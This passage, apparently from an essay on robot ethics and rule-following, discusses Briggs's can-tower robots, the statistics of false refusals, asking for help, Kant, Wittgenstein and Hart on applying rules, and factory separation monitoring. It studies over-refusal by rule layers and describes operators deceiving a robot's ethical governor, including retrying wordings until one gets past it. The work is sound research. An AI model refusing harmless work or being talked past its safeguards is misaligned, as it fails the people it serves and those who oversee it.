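A programmer could easily add that inference. But the red tower might be hidden behind a blue one, or the blue one might topple onto it. Each new ability, such as carrying towers, throwing things or repainting cans, adds more cases. A malicious operator needs only one physically possible consequence that the robot cannot derive. A robot with enough inferences to close all these gaps could end up like R1D1. Briggs imagines an enemy attacking while an armed robot works through millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

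Briggs considers two devices that Ronald Arkin proposed alongside the ethical governor. One lets an identified person override the governor and records who did it. This would free a paralysed robot, but in the can-tower room the person with the override might be the one trying to cheat. The other, a "guilt" counter, makes the robot more cautious after a violation, even if it cannot tell what went wrong. The counter rises only when the robot learns or deduces that it has acted unethically, so if it misses a violation and nobody reports it, the robot becomes no more cautious.

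The operator can also lie. Briggs's next robot, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), has the missing inference about going straight but believes whatever the operator tells it. When the operator claims that GI-1's sensor is faulty and the tower ahead is really green, GI-1 knocks the tower down. GI-2 can test its own sensors and trusts them over the operator's word, so this lie doesn't fool it. But GI-2 has no sensor for ownership, so when the operator claims that the red tower's former owner has given it away, GI-2 knocks the tower down.

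The last version, GI/PS-1 (the added letters stand for "paranoid skeptic"), stops accepting the operator's claims once it has received an unethical order, so lies no longer work on it. Ordinary users complain that this makes it useless. One of them forgot which tower was which, gave a forbidden order by accident, and could not explain the mistake because the robot no longer accepted the user's claims. This is the most persuasive part of the story for household robots, because forgetful owners are much more common than malicious ones.

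The robot would need to find out whether the operator knows the rule, knows that the order will knock over the red tower, and still wants it carried out before it could treat the two kinds of operator differently. Briggs suggests that the robot could ask. If told to go straight, it might point out that this would knock over the red tower, and an honest operator would apologise. A dishonest one could lie again, and Briggs offers no complete way to judge the answer.

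Briggs concludes that even a perfect ethical reasoner would produce unethical behaviour if the robot gave it wrong inputs. To obey even this rule reliably, a robot must therefore also solve the frame problem in moral situations, which means identifying the consequences relevant to the rule without getting stuck on irrelevant ones. It must also infer what the people around it believe and intend. Briggs sees no obstacle in principle to either ability, but regards both as long-standing general problems in AI that may take a long time to solve.

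### Counting misses and false refusals

The dependence on inputs can be put into numbers. Suppose that a rule layer enforces its rule perfectly, so that it blocks every action it recognises as forbidden. Then:

violations = cases where the rule applies × miss rate

A hypothetical robot makes 10,000 decisions, and the rule applies in 100 of them. The robot misses 5% of those cases and wrongly detects a violation in 2% of the other 9,900.

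| | Robot refuses | Robot goes ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Rule does not apply | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The robot commits five violations, and better enforcement software would not prevent any of them. It also refuses 293 times, and only 95 of those refusals, about a third, are warranted. Harmless decisions outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more refusals than the forbidden decisions do. If the rule applied in 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, the same robot would make 950 warranted refusals and 180 false ones. About 84% of its refusals would then be warranted, although the robot would be no better at telling forbidden decisions from harmless ones.

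The designers could make the robot refuse more readily. Suppose this cut the miss rate to 1% and raised the false alarm rate to 10%. The original 10,000 decisions would then include one violation and 990 false refusals, and about one refusal in eleven would be warranted. That might be acceptable for a rule about poisoning guests, but hardly for one about drink cans.

False refusals matter partly because people act on a robot's objections. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe experiments with a real robot, a small humanoid. Participants told it to knock over towers of cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. The robot protested when they chose the red tower. Nearly everyone who chose it while other towers were still standing switched to those, and between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot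 had used up its protests. A person controlled the robot remotely and it did no moral reasoning, so the experiments tested how people respond to a refusal, not whether a robot can recognize when to refuse. But if people give way this readily, 198 mistaken refusals could stop a lot of harmless work.

The miss rate also grows with the number of things a robot has to recognise. Even the can-tower rule has several parts. Before it stops, the robot must recognise that there is a tower in the room, that it is the red one, that the red one belongs to someone else, that the planned path reaches it, and that contact will bring it down. If the robot gets each of these right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it recognises all five is:

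0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

The robot therefore misses nearly 10% of the cases and commits about ten of every 100 forbidden actions, although each component does very well in its own test. This figure assumes that the errors are independent, which is a strong assumption because bad lighting could spoil several judgements at once. Such overlap would lower the miss rate, to only 2% if all the errors fell in the same cases. The highest possible rate, when no two errors ever coincide, is 10%, so the independent case is close to the worst.

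Extra conditions have the opposite effect on false refusals, because the robot refuses only if it believes that all five hold. Suppose it mistakes an absent condition for a present one 2% of the time. It then refuses in about 1.8% of cases where exactly one condition is absent, and in about 0.04% where two are. A narrowly worded rule therefore tends to produce few needless refusals and more misses. Designers can reverse this by having the robot refuse even when only some of the conditions seem to hold.

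These calculations assume a fixed miss rate, which is reasonable for accidents but not for Briggs's operator, who deliberately looks for misses. If the miss rate is 5% and attempts are independent, someone who tries different wordings has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. They can then reuse the wording that worked.

### Does recognition have to be human-like?

M1 and its successors show that obedience depends on recognition, but a robot can recognise a forbidden action in ways nothing like a person's. The red tower's owner could put a wide ring of tape on the floor around it, and an engineer could fit the robot with a sensor that stops its wheels at the tape. The robot would then stop there even if told to "go straight", whatever anyone claimed about colour, without containing any description of a tower. The tape would not protect the tower if the robot could throw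 things, and someone would have to move the tape whenever the tower moved.

A simulator like the Bristol consequence engine could cover more of the physical cases, including the blue tower toppling onto the red one. The robot would only have to check the predicted result for fallen red cans, so it would avoid R1D1's endless deductions.

Human performance is a modest standard for a robot to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often fail to foresee consequences even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do. A robot could miss different consequences than a person does and still break the rule less often.

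Briggs later helped to build a robot that recognised one danger by very simple means. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a small humanoid standing at the edge of a surface. Its programmers had given it a rule that let it decline unsafe actions, and had defined walking forward with no support ahead as unsafe unless an exception applied. When a person told the robot to walk forward, its walking routine switched on its sonar, which detected no support, so the robot refused and explained why. When ordered again, it objected that the action was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and repeated the order, and it walked.

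The sonar reading was enough to trigger the rule, so the robot needed no general understanding of falling. It had less reason to accept the exception. The published exchange doesn't show it checking whether the person had free hands or meant to use them. In this respect, it was as trusting as GI-1. The software did consider a speaker's role and reserved some orders for an administrator, but someone authorized to give an order can still say something false.

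The robot needs a model of other minds largely because it takes facts from conversation. If the can-tower robot accepted changes of ownership only from a register that the current owner controlled, the operator's false story about a gift would have no effect, and the robot would not have to detect the lie. But a real gift would also have no effect until someone updated the register. That would soon become tiresome at home, where people lend and share things all day without recording it.

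Exceptions may pose a deeper problem. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) argues that the frame problem supports the view that no set of exceptionless general principles can fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without such a set. If the red tower had to be knocked over to reach a fire extinguisher, a robot that recognised every case covered by the rule as written would still leave the tower standing.

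### Stopping and asking

For many tasks, a robot does not have to be right every time, because it can stop or ask when it is unsure. Researchers have worked out ways to decide when it should ask. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends weighing uncertainty against what is at stake. A slightly doubtful action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but unacceptable if it cannot. The robot can also look again before asking, since asking whenever its confidence drops would defeat the purpose of having an autonomous robot.

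One method, KnowNo, starts from a list of possible actions and keeps those that are plausible enough. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the robot proceeds if one action is left and asks for help if several are. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the cut-off for plausibility using cases where the right answer is known.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, adapted the technique for simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Each possible action gets a higher score the less likely the navigation software rates it. For each practice route, the researchers record the highest score any correct action received. With n practice routes and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 routes and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th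 smallest score. On a new route under the same conditions, there is at least a 90% chance that the correct action stays on the list at every step.

The researchers also measured how often the navigation software must ask for help to complete more routes. Without help, it completed 71.2% of them. Success rose to 76.9% at an ask rate of 6.4%, 91.1% at 32.3%, and 98.8% at 68.7%. The helper in these tests was a simulator that knew the whole building and never made a mistake, so a tired owner would do worse. The 90% guarantee also depends on new routes resembling the practice ones, and in unfamiliar buildings the method usually fell short of its target for whole routes.

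Answering these questions takes people's attention. In the example with 293 refusals, a robot that asked instead of refusing would put 293 questions to its owner to prevent 95 violations, and the owner might well start saying yes without listening. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, note that frequent or badly timed requests raise an operator's workload and can cause alert fatigue, while late ones can lead to long delays or irreversible failures. They trained a robot explorer to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. In their tests, this reduced unnecessary alerts and improved exploration. But their training rewarded the robot for covering new ground, not for keeping a rule. A robot trained this way might not have asked for help in M1's position, because M1 was making excellent progress as it drove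 towards the red tower.

M1 would not have asked about "Go straight", because the instruction had only one plausible meaning and the robot had no record that the movement would break its rule. Calibration on earlier cases can partly allow for confident mistakes if those cases included similar ones, but they will not include a new trick. Current foundation models can also fail to ask when they should. In tests reported in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), the best model held back on only 39.0% of the instructions it should have queried or declined, though better prompting greatly raised the rate for some models. GI-2 might have been uncertain about the gift of the red tower, but the obvious person to ask was the operator who had invented the gift.

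Asking the operator to clarify an order can itself do harm. Suppose two towers in the room belong to other people, and the operator says "knock down the tower". Many robots that understand speech ask which one as soon as they detect the ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. The question implies that the robot is willing to knock down either. Jackson and Williams warned in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019) that robots could influence human morality in this way. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), they proposed that a robot should check each possible meaning of the order against its moral rules before deciding what to say. To do that, the robot has to recognise whether the rule applies to each tower, which is the ability that asking was supposed to replace.

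## Can further rules say when a rule applies?

A designer whose robot keeps missing cases that a rule covers will naturally add another rule, and this often helps. For example, if the robot fails to recognise a tower of cans, the designer can add that a tower is a stack of three or more. But Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that further rules can never fully settle when a rule applies. His argument applies to anything that obeys rules by consulting them.

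### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A133/B172), Kant distinguishes understanding, the ability to form rules, from judgement, the ability to tell whether a particular thing falls under a rule. If a teacher tries to impart judgement through general instructions, those instructions are more rules, and the pupil needs judgement to apply them. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent people can practise but not teach.

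Consider a delivery robot with the rule "do not leave a parcel where it could get wet":

1. The robot must decide whether a parcel on this doorstep could get wet.
2. Its designer adds a rule that a parcel could get wet anywhere without a roof. The robot must now decide whether the vine-covered trellis above the step is a roof.
3. The designer adds that a roof is a solid surface with no gap wider than a centimetre. The robot must now decide whether the dark line in its camera image is a gap or a shadow.

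Each new rule has its own applicability condition, so however many rules the designer writes, no other rule explains when the last one applies. If the robot could apply a rule only after consulting another, it would never apply any. Whenever the robot successfully applies a rule, it must therefore recognize at least one thing without consulting a rule.

Kant thought this explained why a doctor, judge or politician may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Some lack natural judgement, so they understand the rule in general but cannot tell whether a particular case falls under it. Others have not had enough practice with examples. Kant valued examples for sharpening judgement, though he thought they usually made people's grasp of the rule itself less exact.

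Rules remain useful despite this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* explains that, for Kant, judging involves both following rules and applying them to objects. The designer's additions also helped, because a good definition leaves the robot with a final act of recognition that its sensors can perform. Deciding whether a parcel could get wet takes some knowledge of wind and weather, but a depth camera can measure a gap.

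That act can still be lawful and open to explanation. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. A physicist can describe the bending with an equation, but the strip can bend without anything consulting that equation. Kant allowed for something similar in people. He described the concept "dog" as a rule by which the imagination can outline a four-footed animal, but thought the way we do this lay so deep in the mind that we would probably never discover it.

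### Wittgenstein's pupil

Kant's argument leaves open what would make the robot's last act of recognition correct. Ludwig Wittgenstein addressed that question in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of a pupil who has learned to write number series.

The teacher asks for the series that goes up by two, and the pupil does well in tests up to 1,000. Beyond that point the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that the series continues in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could interpret the explanation oddly too.

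Wittgenstein took the story to show that people must sometimes grasp a rule without interpreting it. If they always had to interpret it, any action would agree with the rule under some interpretation, and nobody could ever obey or break it, a conclusion he rejected. People show that they grasp a rule by what they call "obeying the rule" and "going against it" in each case. A traveller can follow a signpost because there is an established custom of using signposts, and a second signpost explaining the first would depend on the same custom.

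Kant's argument is about an ability that any rule-follower needs, and Wittgenstein's is about the standard for using it correctly. A robot could have a component that classifies things without consulting rules and still go wrong as the pupil did. If 20 new machines appear on the streets and each either is or is not a "vehicle", there are 1,048,576 (2^20) ways to label the set, all consistent with every label people have given so far. Training makes software more likely to produce some of these labellings than others, but whether those are right depends on how people go on using the word, which the existing labels alone do not settle.

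Even so, people are not free to decide afresh each time what a word means. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) makes this point with an example from baseball. The two major American leagues once had different standards for a strike, although they used the same written rulebook. An umpire in one league who applied the other league's standard would have been wrong. A robot umpire that knew only the rulebook could not have told the two standards apart.

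### No vehicles in the park

A shared custom settles familiar cases but may not yet cover new ones. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, illustrated this with a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but does it also forbid bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes? According to Schauer, Hart almost certainly took the idea from a 1931 case in which the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a law about stolen vehicles.

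Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Without a core, people could not use general words to communicate. An object in the penumbra shares some features with the standard case and lacks others. Logic cannot settle whether the rule covers it, because the deduction "no vehicles may enter, this is a vehicle, so it may not enter" can start only after somebody has decided that the object is a vehicle. Hart insisted that a person must take responsibility for that decision.

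In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that rules of interpretation, such as definitions, can reduce the doubt about when a rule applies but cannot remove it. They are themselves general rules, written in general words that need interpreting, which leads to the same regress that Kant described.

Hart adds two reasons why the doubt would remain even with a more exact language. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but it never occurred to them to choose between quiet and a child's electric toy car. A strict definition would settle that question in advance without anyone having weighed the child's pleasure against the noise.

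Suppose a park authority sends its rule to a company that runs two kinds of delivery machine. One is a driverless van, which the rule clearly forbids. The other is a six-wheeled robot the size of a picnic cooler. It moves by itself and carries goods, as vehicles do, but it is no faster or louder than a pedestrian.

The authority defines a vehicle as any self-propelled machine that carries people or goods. The six-wheeled robot must now go round the park, but so must anyone in an electric wheelchair, so the authority exempts mobility aids. The company then asks whether a robot counts as a mobility aid if it carries shopping for a customer who walks beside it and cannot lift the bags. The authority replaces the definition and the exemption with a ban on powered machines that weigh more than 30 kilograms, apart from wheelchairs. The robot weighs 26 kilograms empty and 34 with a full load, and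 the authority has not specified which weight counts.

The authority made progress, since each revision settled the case that prompted it. The status of a van driving through the gate was never in doubt, and most of the company's machines will eventually have a clear status too. But every revision also used new general words, and sooner or later someone will apply them to a machine the authority had not considered.

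Doubts of this kind differ from ordinary borderline cases. A rule that drivers must use their lights after dark is vague about dusk, and whoever writes the rule knows this. Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who introduced the term "open texture", used it to mean that even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected turns up. Schauer illustrates this with J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Waismann was writing about whether statements can be conclusively verified, and Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against carrying Waismann's stricter claims over into Hart's theory of law. Hart needs only the modest claim that no definition can prevent every unforeseen doubt about how a rule applies.

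Sometimes a rule's words are clear and the result is still bad. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked Hart about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, because a truck on a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle. In that example, a railway station forbids sleeping to keep homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. A security robot with a heart-rate sensor could establish beyond doubt that the passenger was asleep. It would be using the word "sleeping" correctly, but it would still throw out a customer with a ticket.

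| Situation at the park gate | What is in doubt | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The van approaches a gate that it can clearly identify | Nothing | The robot's ordinary recognition |
| Fog hides the sign, so the van cannot tell which gate this is | A fact | A better sensor or a map |
| The six-wheeled robot arrives with groceries | Whether "vehicle" covers it | A decision by the park authority |
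| The van arrives with a defibrillator for a visitor who has collapsed | Whether the rule should hold here | An exception, from someone entitled to make one |

Better perception helps only with the fog. When a robot misses a case or wrongly refuses, there is a right answer that it failed to find. With the groceries, there may be no right answer until someone with the authority to decide gives one, so even a robot with perfect sensors should ask that person.

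### Can anyone write morality down?

Park rules are simple, and the people who write them can amend them. Some philosophers doubt that moral requirements can be written down as rules. John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that, however carefully someone turned a good person's outlook into a code, there would be cases in which applying the code mechanically would seem wrong. He drew on Wittgenstein's story of the pupil, which shows that even in arithmetic no formula by itself keeps a person consistent, although we tend to imagine that one must.

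Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further. He argues that a fact which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it stops being one if I learn that you stole the book from the library. Dancy infers that moral thought does not depend on general principles, and that a good judge looks closely at how the facts of each case fit together.

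Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this view to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. Their first objection is roughly that fighting justly requires moral judgement, which a machine could reproduce only if people could reduce it to a list of principles for the machine to follow. Nobody can, they argue, so a machine will make moral mistakes even when it has the facts right.

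Purves and colleagues' second objection is that even a weapon that made no mistakes would not act for the right reasons, because it has no attitudes towards reasons at all. This objection does not depend on whether anyone can write morality down. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, whom we would be uneasy about sending to war even if the soldier obeyed every law. They think there is always a serious reason against using these weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

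The first objection is strong against a machine like Arkin's ethical governor, which works through a list of rules, but weaker against machines in general. McDowell and Dancy deny that anyone can state, in moral terms people could understand and use, principles that give the right verdict in every case. This does not show that no computer program could give the right verdicts, because a program's instructions may only add and multiply numbers, without mentioning promises, civilians or harm. To rule out such a program, a critic would need a separate argument that no computation can reproduce good judgement.

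The frame problem is a difficulty for the common view in cognitive science that thinking consists in manipulating representations according to rules like those of a computer program. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use this problem in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* to argue that people master morality without exceptionless principles.

This gives particularists some support, since it removes one reason to think that such principles must exist, namely that people could not manage without them. But it does not show that the principles don't exist. Children learn to speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, yet linguists can write much of it down.

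The difficulty of explaining relevance also does not prove that no machine could judge it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frame problem to argue that computational models cannot capture the most interesting activities of the mind. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that his argument assumes a standard of rationality that nobody could meet. If the standard is one that a thinker could meet at least in principle, the argument gives no reason to think the mind is impossible to model.

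### The case for principles

Defenders of principles can accept much of this. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross proposed a short list of "prima facie duties": to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return kindnesses, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it. If I have promised to meet a friend and pass a serious accident on the way, the promise still counts in favour of going on, but the duty to help outweighs it.

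Ross offers no formula for weighing conflicting duties. He says people must study the situation until they form an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that this is never more than an opinion. His list of rules stays short because it leaves that decision to judgement. Michael and Susan Anderson took up his approach in GenEth, a program that learned from ethicists' verdicts how to balance the duties. Before a robot in a patient's bedroom could apply what GenEth learned, it would have to work out for itself which duties were at stake.

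Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer Dancy more directly in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept that the same fact can count differently in different cases, but deny that this rules out principles, because a principle can include the conditions on which a reason depends. In the case of the stolen book, the principle might be that borrowing something from a person is a reason to return it to them, provided they had a right to lend it. Someone who stole the book from a library had no such right, so the principle gives no reason to return it to them. Dancy would need to show that the list of such conditions never ends, which an example of one condition cannot do.

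McKeever and Ridge also defend principles with an open clause, under which a fact is a reason unless something else in the situation defeats it. I think this fairly describes how many people treat promises. For a robot, however, the open clause brings back the problem of recognition. The principle is short and true, but to use it the robot must notice the library stamp in the book and understand why it matters.

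Supporters of principles do not deny this. Brad Hooker, who argues in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that right actions are those allowed by the best set of general rules, accepts that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and judgement. Much of the dispute over particularism is about what makes actions right, but the two sides largely agree that recognising when a rule applies takes more than a list of principles.

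### Why a crude rule can be worth keeping

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) explains what people would lose if a robot followed the purpose of its rules instead of their letter, as the discussion above might suggest it should. A rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, and age is a rough guide to responsibility. The rule covers too much because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and too little because it admits reckless adults. A "no dogs" sign in a restaurant similarly excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

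An official who corrects every such misfit treats the rule as a rule of thumb and drops it whenever it does not serve its purpose. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. In rule-based decision-making, the wording is itself a reason to act, even where it fits the purpose badly. Schauer regards these as ends of a scale and argues that only officials towards the rule-based end really have rules. A police officer told to stop cars going faster than 55 miles per hour needs to find out how fast they are going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is.

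The condition "over 55 miles per hour" makes a rule much easier for a robot to apply, because it replaces a condition that can only be recognised with experience of roads, weather and drivers. Something must still measure the speed, so Schauer's defence does not avoid Kant's regress, but it allows people to end the regress at a radar gun if they accept some bad results.

Whether a rule's bad results are acceptable depends partly on how well the robot would do without the rule. Suppose that the park rule gives a bad result in 5 of every 100 deliveries, because the trip would have disturbed nobody, and that the robot misapplies the rule in one more, for a total of 6. If the robot instead judged for itself whether each trip would disturb visitors, and got 12 of 100 wrong, the rule would be better. If it got only 3 wrong, the rule would make the results worse. Schauer makes a related point about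 judges, arguing that it is more useful to ask what rules to give the judges we have than to ask, as critics often do, what an ideal judge should do.

A robot with excellent judgement would weaken this argument but not defeat it, because Schauer defends rules mainly as a way of allocating power. If Congress decided that maturity now comes later and raised the minimum age for senators from 30 to 35, people would object even if Congress was right, because the Constitution does not leave the choice to Congress. In his later article, Schauer argues that we must sometimes accept a bad result if we are to stop judges, bureaucrats or police officers from rewriting a rule to suit their own, possibly mistaken, view of what is best. A robot's owner could want it to keep to a rule's wording for the same reason.

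A rule's purpose also serves further purposes. The park authority wants quiet so that visitors can enjoy themselves, and it wants them to enjoy themselves for the sake of the town's well-being. A robot that may set aside the rule for the sake of quiet can stop there, but only if its designer tells it to. Otherwise the same reasoning would let it set aside quiet for enjoyment, then enjoyment for well-being, until it was weighing every consideration for each delivery.

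Few people would want the van with the defibrillator to wait at the gate, and Schauer does not think that rules must always be followed. He describes American law as giving rules presumptive force, so that officials follow them unless there is a strong enough reason not to. One objection is that an official cannot rule out such a reason without examining everything, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Schauer tentatively answers that officials need only take a quick look, and follow the rule unless they notice an obvious reason not to.

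The answer is plausible for people, who would find it hard to overlook a visitor lying on the ground. A robot notices only what its designers or its training have prepared it to notice, so the quick look may be the hardest part of the procedure for it. A designer could list a few emergencies that suspend the park rule, but the robot would still have to recognise them.

### What could do the recognising?

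A camera system trained on labelled pictures meets one of the regress's requirements, because it can classify a new picture without using a definition of a dog or any other statement about dogs. During training, software adjusts millions of numbers until the system's outputs match the labels that people chose. This resembles the practice with examples that Kant recommended to doctors and judges.

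The system runs on a program, which consists of rules, but the computer's circuits carry out a multiplication much as the thermostat's strip bends. The computer does not first have to judge whether a multiplication rule applies to its inputs. If following physical or mathematical laws were enough to restart the regress, human brains would face it too.

However, a robot could end the regress by tossing a coin to decide whether each animal was a dog, since it would then classify without consulting a rule. The robot's classifications must also agree with people's use of the word, including in cases unlike those it trained on. Success in earlier cases does not guarantee this agreement. Wittgenstein's pupil passed every test of adding 2 up to 1,000, then continued with 1,004 and 1,008. No philosophical argument can establish in advance whether a particular system's classifications will agree with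 people's.

How much evidence testing can provide depends on the word. For "dog", testers can collect thousands of new pictures with labels that nearly everyone accepts. But people disagree about whether some machines count as a "vehicle", so testers will need a decision from the park authority before they can mark the robot's answers about those machines right or wrong.

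## Which rules can a robot keep without common sense?

A robot can keep a rule without common sense if its sensors can measure the rule's condition and people keep the surroundings much as the rule's writers expected. "Stop if anything comes within a metre" is one such rule. The robot only has to measure a distance and doesn't need to know whether a welder, a visitor or a trolley is approaching. Factory robots have worked under such rules for about a decade, and they are the best evidence that rules can govern a machine that understands almost nothing.

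### Stopping before anyone reaches the arm

Speed and separation monitoring lets people share a space with a moving robot arm by slowing the arm as someone approaches and stopping it before they can touch it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the method in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. An arm needs time to stop, so it has to start braking while the person is still some way off. The specification calls the smallest permissible gap the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula:

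S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover before the arm stops. S_r is how far the arm moves before it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a body part that enters the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and needs total margins of 0.20 metres. The system does not measure the person's walking speed, so it assumes a standard worst case of 1.6 metres per second.

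| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The arm moves before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The arm moves while braking steadily to a stop | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Margins for intrusion and measurement error | | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The world model in this example consists of one changing number, the distance to the nearest thing, and a few constants that engineers measured or looked up beforehand. With the same brakes, the arm would need 2.12 metres at twice the speed and 0.69 metres at half the speed.

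*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes how two working factory cells apply the rule. In each cell, a horizontal laser scanner watches a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around it. The robot runs at its normal speed while the warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. When someone is in the warning field but outside the protective field, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. If the protective field ended at 1.09 metres and the warning field at 2 metres, the robot would run at 45% of its normal speed when a person was 1.5 metres away. More elaborate formulas exist, but a linear one is easy for safety assessors to follow.

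Speed and separation monitoring has most of the features of an external rule base. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that observer systems outside the robot do the monitoring. These systems act as a rule layer, and the rules are distances and speeds that an engineer can read and change.

ISO has since included most of the 2016 specification in the current edition of its main standard for industrial robot installations, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the distance formula, once in a separate advisory document, is now in an annex that binds anyone who follows the standard. The new edition also ties the method more closely to functional safety, which concerns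 how reliably the sensors, software and brakes work. It requires protection against unauthorised changes to the safety settings, and checksums, short codes that reveal whether a setting has changed. The people who maintain such a rule base can therefore still amend it, but other people will find it hard to do so unnoticed.

### Why the scanner doesn't need to recognise people

The formula is about people, but most of the sensors that enforce it cannot recognise a person. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, note that laser scanners and proximity sensors cannot tell people from other moving objects. In Tech Briefs' *Sound Off How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators*, Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that his laboratory used laser scanners at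 ankle height, and that something as simple as a light curtain, a row of beams that a person interrupts by walking through, could also work.

The scanner's inability to tell people from objects is an advantage for safety. The engineers have replaced the condition "a person is near" with "something is near", which is true whenever a person is near and often when nobody is. A robot that had to identify a person before stopping would not stop for anyone it failed to identify, perhaps because they were crouching or carrying a large box. The scanner avoids those failures but causes more false refusals, such as stopping for an empty trolley.

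A larger field produces more false refusals, which cost money. Bajrami and colleagues found that people often cross a large field on their way somewhere else, and each crossing stops and restarts the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the distance formula then requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size therefore depends on how much passing traffic the cell gets, and nobody knows that when installing it.

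The researchers mounted a camera beside each cell for several shifts, with software that tracked people and classified them as working at the cell or just passing. They then replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields, counted the stops each field would have caused, and weighed those stops against the drawback of running the robot more slowly. They found that the safety distance in one cell could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average over the test period.

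The camera system comes closer to common sense than the scanner does, since it has to judge why a person is there. But it never controls the robot and only suggests a field size, which a safety engineer reviews before anyone installs it. If the camera system makes a mistake, it can suggest a poor field size, but the scanner still stops the robot for whatever enters the field. According to Bajrami and colleagues, the participating companies would not have allowed the cameras in without this separation.

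Other researchers have tried to add recognition to the control loop, mainly to save time. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* distinguishes people from the other robots and driverless vehicles that enter a robot's workspace. Bricher and Müller used cameras and deep learning to locate individual body parts, because a robot arm can safely touch some parts harder than others. Their robot finished its task up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

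Recognition also takes time, which increases the distance the formula requires. In the worked example, every extra tenth of a second before the arm reacts adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the arm are both still moving. If software took 0.5 seconds to identify what was approaching, instead of 0.1, the required distance would grow from 1.09 to 2.13 metres. Adding recognition would therefore enlarge the field and, unless the software was good at ignoring trolleys, cause more stops.

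### Measuring something less physical

Distance is easy to measure, so a robot can keep a rule about it. Michael and Susan Anderson tried to show that a robot could also keep a rule about respect and care in a narrow setting, if people first turned the relevant facts into numbers.

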